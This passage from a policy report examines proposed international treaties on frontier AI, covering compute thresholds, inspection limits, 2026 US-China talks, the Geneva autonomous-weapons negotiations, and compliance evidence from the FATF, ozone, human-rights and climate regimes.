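|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

After three years, inspectors would have to track individual chips. After five, the ban would have to cover training runs small enough to have needed no permission when the treaty began. The draft therefore also restricts research. If those restrictions worked, the limits could be lowered much more slowly.

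Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed to reach the same performance by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Some recent gains come from having a model do more computation when it answers, which a limit on training does not restrict.

Someone therefore has to revise the threshold often. Scholefield and colleagues would leave this to the institutes. In the superintelligence agreement, the head of the technical body could lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the old limit would return after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted the change. Developers could then train more capable models every year under the old limit.

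### What inspectors could see and miss

| What they examine | How they could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales reports, customs data, a register of chips | Chips sold before tracking began, and small clusters |
| Data centres | Satellite and infrared images, electricity use | What the computers inside are doing |
| Cloud customers | Providers' reports on who uses how much computing power | Developers that own their hardware |
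| Code, data and other documents | Review at the training site | Training runs that nobody declared |
| Researchers | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Work by staff who keep it secret |
| Test results | Independent tests with access to the model | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |

Checking hardware is fairly promising because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and few companies can make them. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial data the most practical source of evidence, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, then monitoring devices built into the chips. However, the most practical methods also provide the least information. Customs data can show that a company bought 10,000 chips, but not whether it is using them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

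Telling these apart currently requires people on site. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access at first and replace some of it with tamper-resistant devices once those exist. Governments would also have to find the chips that companies already own. If some owners did not declare their chips, the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding more.

Research is harder to check than hardware because satellite images cannot reveal work on better algorithms. The draft relies on the fact that few people have the necessary skills, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Interviewing that many is feasible, but a government determined to hide a project could choose its staff carefully.

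Inspectors need to find a breach soon enough for the threat of retaliation to matter, though they do not need to catch every one. They cannot stop a government that breaks the agreement openly. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that expelled the inspectors might be able to resume large-scale training quickly. Destroying the chips would give other countries much more warning, possibly a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

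### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In May, they discussed AI safeguards in Beijing but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted restrictions (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Axios described the result as a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

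The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term could cause confusion in a treaty, because the White House uses it for AI in general, whereas Scher and colleagues use it only for AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The American and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two countries' accounts of the meeting differed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders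 agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The Chinese wording is broader, since it covers civilian AI too, but it does not commit anyone to a particular action. Bessent's version is more specific but still weak, because an officer who approved a list of targets in a few seconds would be "involved" in the decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

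Neither version covers training, testing or inspections, so the talks have not brought any of the three designs much closer to adoption. The incident channel may be the most useful result. Scher and colleagues would introduce their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, and a working channel could be part of that first stage. But the two countries are still competing over the hardware that a treaty would have to monitor. BigGo Finance also reported that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

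### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can find, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument. The parties will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

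Most participating governments wanted stronger rules. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four others had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding text. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient. Since the parties decide by consensus, either country could block the proposal.

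Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week:

- At the start, the proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer had to be binding.
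- By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the outcome is not in dispute. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass could be half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

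A treaty on frontier AI could avoid giving 128 countries a veto. Under the superintelligence agreement, only the United States and China would have a veto at first. That would make decisions faster if both wanted the treaty, but it would not have helped in Geneva, where the United States was one of the main opponents.

### The case for a treaty

A treaty could assure governments, as a pledge does not, that other countries will also restrict their AI developers. In the weakest-link example, a country restricts its developers only if it believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will do the same. Remarks after a summit give it little reason to believe this, but regular reports from inspectors inside the other country's data centres might persuade it. Such assurance works only if both governments already consider the danger serious.

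A treaty would also spread the burden across countries. If one country makes a developer delay a model, a foreign competitor can take that developer's customers, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI would support a pause only if their rivals also stopped. But the same limit can burden some countries more than others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead under a cap on training. China would worry that if the agreement collapsed, the United States would still have far more hardware with which to race ahead.

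Treaties are usually more durable than domestic policy. A treaty might have kept President Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers in place after the 2024 election. But governments can leave treaties, as the United States did with the Paris Agreement. A treaty on frontier AI would need a long notice period for withdrawal to give other countries time to respond, preferably with inspectors staying until it ends.

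### The case against, and some replies

Negotiations may take too long. The Council of Europe's members began exploring their convention in 2019, and it is still not in force. Supporters of a frontier treaty reply that waiting will make the problem harder, because more chips will spread to more places and, once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. That is a good reason to start early, but it does not shorten the negotiations. An agreement between two countries would probably be quicker than one among 128, and countries can adopt national testing rules without waiting for either.

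Critics can also point to the gaps in verification. A treaty that honest countries obeyed and others secretly broke could be worse than none, because the countries that cheated would gain the lead. Supporters can reply that cheating on a large scale is difficult while frontier training needs so many chips. This seems right for now, but whether it remains so depends on the same trend that makes thresholds outdated. If a dangerous model needed only a few chips, none of the methods in the table would reliably find it.

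A treaty without the leading powers would do little about frontier models, and the United States has said it totally rejects global governance of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others did not, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up, so an agreement between these two would provide a useful delay even if nobody else joined. Trager and colleagues would use trade to bring in reluctant countries, but this works only if the treaty's members include a large market. European governments, for example, would be unlikely to cut off American AI products and chips to punish the United States for staying out.

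The remaining objection is that the superintelligence agreement would give governments too much power. Two governments could veto medium-sized training runs anywhere in the coalition, and authorities would keep track of researchers and their work. A government could misuse that information against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave as few as one to ten people with unrivalled power. This argument is persuasive only to those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. It also depends on someone being able to control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think unlikely with current methods.

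Narrower powers, public reporting and independent courts would reduce the danger of abuse, although courts cannot easily restrain a government that controls them. Jurisdictional certification largely avoids this danger by leaving each country's regulator in charge, but then nobody outside the country can stop a dangerous training run.

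## What has made national commitments hold in other fields

Certifying national AI regulators would pressure countries to regulate by threatening them with lost trade. Governments have tried similar pressure against money laundering and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They have also signed human rights treaties with little international enforcement, and passed more than a thousand national laws and policies on climate change. These four fields offer much more evidence than AI does about when commitments change behaviour.

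None of these international bodies is a close match for AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert studies of such bodies, advises against looking for one to copy and suggests asking which of their functions AI needs. That is sensible advice, although Microsoft has a stake in the outcome because it would be subject to any resulting rules.

### What a high rate of compliance can hide

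Realist theorists of international relations believe that states keep their word only while it suits them. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, says the dominance of these theorists after the Second World War pushed the study of compliance to the margins. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume instead that states tend to keep their treaties. They argue that officials save time by following an agreed rule instead of weighing its costs and benefits again, that states can refuse treaties that go against their interests, and that most governments feel some obligation to obey the law. They do not claim to have measured compliance and doubt that anyone could, since it is unclear how to score a country like Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

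In their view, few breaches are deliberate. Most have other causes:

- The treaty's wording is ambiguous, so governments can disagree in good faith about what it requires.
- The state lacks the capacity to carry out its promise.
- The treaty calls for social or economic changes that take time.

Scholars who share this "managerial" view recommend settling disputes about what a treaty means, giving technical and financial help, and making each state's conduct more visible. They see little use for sanctions, which are expensive and work mainly against weak countries.

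Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance may show only that states promised what they would have done anyway. This objection also applies to the Paris Agreement.

Downs and colleagues define the "depth" of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each threatens to retaliate if the other cheats. At a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

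Some of the historical evidence fits this argument. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, so neither side had much reason to cheat. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as their commitments became deeper. Under the old trade agreement, a country that lost a case could block the ruling. The World Trade Organization, set up in the 1990s, instead approved retaliation unless every member objected.

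Other treaties fit the argument of Downs and colleagues less well. START, for example, cut nuclear warheads by about 40% without enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. They may be right, but their argument depends heavily on estimates of what states would otherwise have done.

Chayes and Chayes give an example of compliance without success. Members of the international whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

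The treaties on oil pollution from ships offer evidence for both sides. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged 3 to 30 times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which prevent much of the pollution. Almost all tankers complied, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, which supports the managerial emphasis on visibility. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines for illegal discharges.

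The two explanations apply to different breaches, and AI has examples of both. If an African data protection authority has no specialists who can test an algorithm, training and money would help. Leading AI companies had the capacity to pause when they weakened their promises to do so.

States can also use ambiguous wording to test the limits of an agreement. A 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed certain radars only on the periphery of each country. The Soviet Union placed some of them up to 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. States could test phrases such as "where appropriate" in AI agreements in the same way.

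### Money laundering: do markets punish laggards?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations are not binding, but most countries have committed to them. The recommendations require banks, for example, to find out who really owns an account and to report suspicious payments.

Roughly every ten years, a team of experts reviews each country's laws, visits the country and drafts a report. The country can comment on the draft before FATF's members discuss it and decide whether to list the country as deficient. FATF first used lists in 2000, after more than a decade of relying on peer pressure. Most listed countries face closer monitoring or extra checks on their transactions. By the time of the research described below, FATF had called for stronger countermeasures only against Iran and North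 Korea.

Many officials believe that banks and investors avoid countries on blacklists used to combat terrorist financing. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that this market pressure drives governments to change their policies. Using quarterly banking data for 2010–2015, Morse found that cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of lending between banks, were about 14% lower when a country was listed.

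Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) questioned that result in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*. In a later version of their analysis, they point out that gaps in the data had reduced Morse's main sample from 47 countries to ten. They removed the economic control variables that caused the gaps, and the result for the ten countries barely changed. They then reran the test with all 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF had never listed.

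| Test | Observations | Estimated change in bank liabilities after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse's model, repeated | 656 | 14–15% lower |
| Same observations, no controls | 656 | 14% lower |
| All available countries, no controls | 2,680 | 2–3% lower, not statistically significant |
| Most countries, with missing data filled in by estimation | 2,500 | About 5% higher, not statistically significant |

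The margin of error in the third test runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%, so an average fall of 14% is unlikely. The researchers also found no significant drop in foreign direct investment, incoming portfolio investment or World Bank aid.

Banks may pay little attention to FATF's lists because they have better information. They have to consult dozens or hundreds of other lists, and they can buy risk profiles of individual clients from specialist firms. Some banks also ignore the underlying rules. When Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as clients with suspicious profiles and approached banks around the world, many banks were willing to serve them.

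The average could hide harm to some countries. Governments that expect the most damage have the strongest reason to reform before FATF lists them, so the countries that are listed may be those with the least to lose. Listing would then look harmless even if the threat of it was effective.

Governments act as if they believe the threat. One official compared the prospect of listing to "a gun to the head", and fear of the lists led industry groups and policymakers in Thailand and the Philippines to push for reform. Case-Ruchala and Nance call this a "rational myth", a shared belief that changes what governments do even without good evidence for it. But the belief has changed laws more than bank behavior. Soft law with outside review can therefore produce statutes, at least while governments fear the consequences of failing. This is not good evidence that it reduces money laundering.

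An AI version of FATF would face further problems. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU support FATF and control most of the financial system that other countries need. In frontier AI, the United States and China have that kind of power, and they are also the countries that most need reviewing. A ten-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI. Proposals to license developers would give cloud providers a role like that of banks, and the experience with fictitious clients suggests that someone would need to check the providers too.

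### The ozone layer: trade restrictions and cheap substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Later amendments required members to phase out CFCs. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, after a few years, could not sell to them either. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

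An invented example shows how the trade restrictions could bring in reluctant countries. Suppose that switching away from CFCs costs a country 4, and that losing all its trade in CFCs and related products would cost it 10. Members account for a share s of that trade. If the country stays out, it loses 10s. If it joins, it pays 4 and loses its trade with non-members, which costs 10(1 − s). Joining is cheaper when

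4 + 10(1 − s) < 10s

which means that s must be above 0.7. If a new substitute cuts the cost of switching from 4 to 1, the threshold falls to 0.55. Trade restrictions therefore work only once enough countries have joined, and cheap substitutes make that point easier to reach. Barrett and Dannenberg's result that linking a public good to trade produces a coordination game has the same logic.

It is hard to tell how much each factor contributed, because substitutes, trade restrictions and the fund all came within a few years of each other, and there is only one ozone treaty to study. China and India joined after the fund was set up, which suggests that money mattered to them, but by then their trade with members was also at risk.

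Downs and colleagues doubt that the first version of the treaty changed much. Most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. They quote Murdoch and Sandler, who concluded from an empirical study that the protocol recorded cuts "that polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". They also quote Barrett's view that the protocol may have brought the world little more benefit than countries would have achieved separately. If so, the benefits of reducing CFCs outweighed the costs for many rich countries.

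These criticisms are stronger for 1987 than for later years, when the limits became much stricter and poorer countries joined. They do not show what those countries would have done without the fund or the threat to their trade. The treaty was also fairly easy to change because, as Chayes and Chayes note, its members can alter some technical provisions by a vote, without negotiating a new treaty. An AI agreement with a computing threshold would need a similar procedure.

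CFCs were easier to deal with than frontier AI in two other ways. Companies could replace CFCs and still sell refrigerators, but no safe substitute offers everything a more capable AI model would. CFCs also gave their producers no military advantage that could outweigh the loss of trade.

### Human rights: enforcement from inside the country

Countries can rarely use retaliation to enforce human rights treaties. If a government tortures its citizens, other countries usually lose nothing directly, and they would gain nothing by torturing their own people in response. United Nations committees can criticise governments after reviewing their reports, but cannot impose penalties, so most of the pressure to comply has to come from inside the country.

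Simmons argued in a 2009 book, *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, that ratification can create this pressure by putting a subject on the legislative agenda, giving courts a text to apply, and helping campaigners gain support by pointing to something the government has already accepted. Using statistical comparisons of many countries and detailed studies of a few, Simmons found the clearest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People in stable democracies already had most of the rights in question, while those in dictatorships could seldom organise freely or win in court.

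A 2002 study by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway is less encouraging. It compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas, including torture, fair trials and civil liberties. Countries that had ratified treaties did not reliably behave better than others, and in some cases they behaved worse than their circumstances would predict. Governments could apparently gain approval by ratifying a treaty without changing what they did. Chayes and Chayes also acknowledge this possibility, although they consider deliberate breaches generally rare.

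Neither result shows whether treaties improve behaviour, because governments choose whether to ratify. Governments that already plan to improve may be the most willing to ratify, which would make treaties look more effective than they are. Governments under heavy criticism may also ratify to relieve the pressure, which would make treaties look harmful.

The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors now look harder and judge more strictly than they did in the 1980s, so the same conduct would receive a worse score today. After adjusting for this, he found that respect for human rights had improved over time and that countries bound by the treaty against torture tended to have better records. AI indexes could have the same problem as researchers get better at finding harmful systems.

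Domestic enforcement suits ethics provisions better than safety provisions. If a computer wrongly rejects someone's welfare claim, that person has a reason to sue, if they know a computer was involved. A dangerous frontier model may have no identifiable victim until it is too late for a court to help. China, one of the two countries that matter most for such models, also has no independent courts and gives campaigners little freedom. Campaigners and courts could do more in the United States, but a treaty would help them only if the country ratified it and judges could apply it.

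### Climate laws: do statutes change outcomes?

Climate policy is the best test of whether national laws work, because researchers can compare many laws with a measured outcome. In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) studied 1,092 laws in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. They used the Grantham Research Institute's database *Climate Change Laws of the World*, which includes acts of parliament, executive orders and major policies.

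They compared each country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP with the number of climate laws it had. Their model separates laws passed in the previous three years from older ones, which have had more time to take effect. It also allows for permanent differences between countries, worldwide trends such as cheaper solar power, and national factors such as income and the business cycle. Leaving out those other factors, the result is

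ln(emissions ÷ GDP) = −0.0078 × recent laws − 0.0179 × older laws

Each recent law is associated with emissions about 0.8% lower, and each older law with about 1.8% lower. A country with two recent laws and five older ones would emit about 10% less than with none (e^(−0.105) ≈ 0.90).

In the long term, an act of parliament was associated with a reduction of about 2.5%, while executive orders had no statistically significant effect. The estimated long-term effect of a law was 2.4% in the countries that scored highest for the rule of law and 0.3% in those that scored lowest.

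The contrast between acts and orders fits the American experience with AI, where President Biden's reporting rule ended with his order. But legal form may not be the whole explanation, because a vague act might work no better than a vague order. Eskander and Fankhauser note that many of the executive policies in the database are mainly aspirational.

The method also cannot fully separate the effect of laws from the effect of politics. If voters in a country become more worried about climate change, parliament may pass more laws while households and companies cut emissions for their own reasons. The model would count some of those cuts as effects of the laws.

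Two later studies support the view that policies reduce emissions, but give smaller totals:

| Study | Policies and countries | Method | Estimated reduction in CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eskander and Fankhauser | 1,092 laws, 133 countries, 1999–2016 | Compare emissions with the number of laws | 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016 |
| Arvanitopoulos and colleagues | 3,917 policies, 43 countries, 2000–2022 | Similar | 3.1 billion tonnes in 2022 |
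| Stechemesser and colleagues | About 1,500 policies, 41 countries, 1998–2022 | Look for sudden drops in emissions, then for policies that could explain them | 0.6–1.8 billion tonnes in total |

*Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) also examines countries' targets and institutions. Emissions per unit of GDP fell faster in countries with long-term targets or a dedicated energy or climate ministry. They also fell faster in countries with targets for total emissions than in those with relative targets. Too few countries had independent advisory bodies for the researchers to estimate their effect.

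*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test of cause and effect. It compared emissions in each sector, such as transport, with those in similar countries and found 69 large drops. Of these, 63 came within about two years of a new or tighter policy, and most of those coincided with two or more policies. In Britain, emissions from electricity fell sharply after the government introduced a minimum carbon price, but the government had also tightened pollution standards and announced the end of coal power.

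Some of the rest of the 1,500 policies may have worked, because the method detects only drops of at least 4.5–13% and so misses policies that work gradually. But the finding does suggest that a law on its own seldom causes a large and rapid change.

AI policy has no equivalent of the yearly emissions figures that make such studies possible. A researcher comparing AI statutes in 133 countries would have no agreed measure of harm to use as the outcome. Severe accidents are also rare, so even a good safety law might show no effect for years. Climate laws act on factories and cars inside the country, whereas AI models easily cross borders.

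### The conditions for a commitment to hold

The four cases, together with the tanker and trade rules, give some evidence that five conditions help commitments hold. The ratings in the table reflect how well the studies separate each condition from other explanations.

| Condition | Best support | Main reason for doubt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable duty | Tanker owners installed the required tanks after years of ignoring discharge limits | Ports gained a stronger penalty at the same time | Moderate |
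| Regular outside review | Governments change their laws to pass FATF reviews | They may fear the lists more than the reviews, and banks often ignore the rules | Weak to moderate |
| A cost for failure | Detention of tankers, retaliation over trade | FATF listing has little measurable financial effect | Moderate for direct penalties, weak for market pressure |
| Domestic groups able to enforce | Some human rights treaties, and climate laws in countries with a strong rule of law | Studies of human rights conflict, and the rule of law may stand for other strengths | Moderate, but only in some political systems |
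| Help for weaker states | Developing countries joined the ozone treaty after it offered money | They also faced trade restrictions | Weak |

The conditions may depend on one another. The treaty that limited the navies of the United States, Japan and others in the 1920s set a clear duty, with measurable limits on the size of ships. But review was poor, and American officials missed most of Japan's violations. Violations also had few consequences, because domestic politics discouraged a response to those the officials did know about.

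The tanker rule suggests that AI rules should impose a duty that an inspector can check without judging the developer's intentions. A country could, for example, allow a model to be sold only with a dated report from an accredited evaluator. Unlike a separate ballast tank, which physically prevents pollution, a test report does not make a model safe, and officials would still need to keep the test up to date.

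Help is worth offering despite weak evidence for it, because it can show why a country is falling short. If a government receives money and trained staff and still does not enforce its AI law, lack of capacity becomes a less convincing excuse. Help for poorer countries would do more for ethics provisions than for frontier safety, since the countries that build the most capable models can afford to test them.

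Downs and colleagues suggest limiting membership to states that will seldom need to break the rules, so that members can agree on deeper commitments and enforce them. The researchers are unsure whether governments have to choose between a deep agreement and a wide one. For frontier AI the choice may be easier than for climate change, because few countries have leading developers.

Governments also decide how severe their own penalties are. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders set trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still protect an important industry when domestic pressure becomes too strong. A government with leading AI companies would have the same reason to keep the penalties in an AI treaty low.
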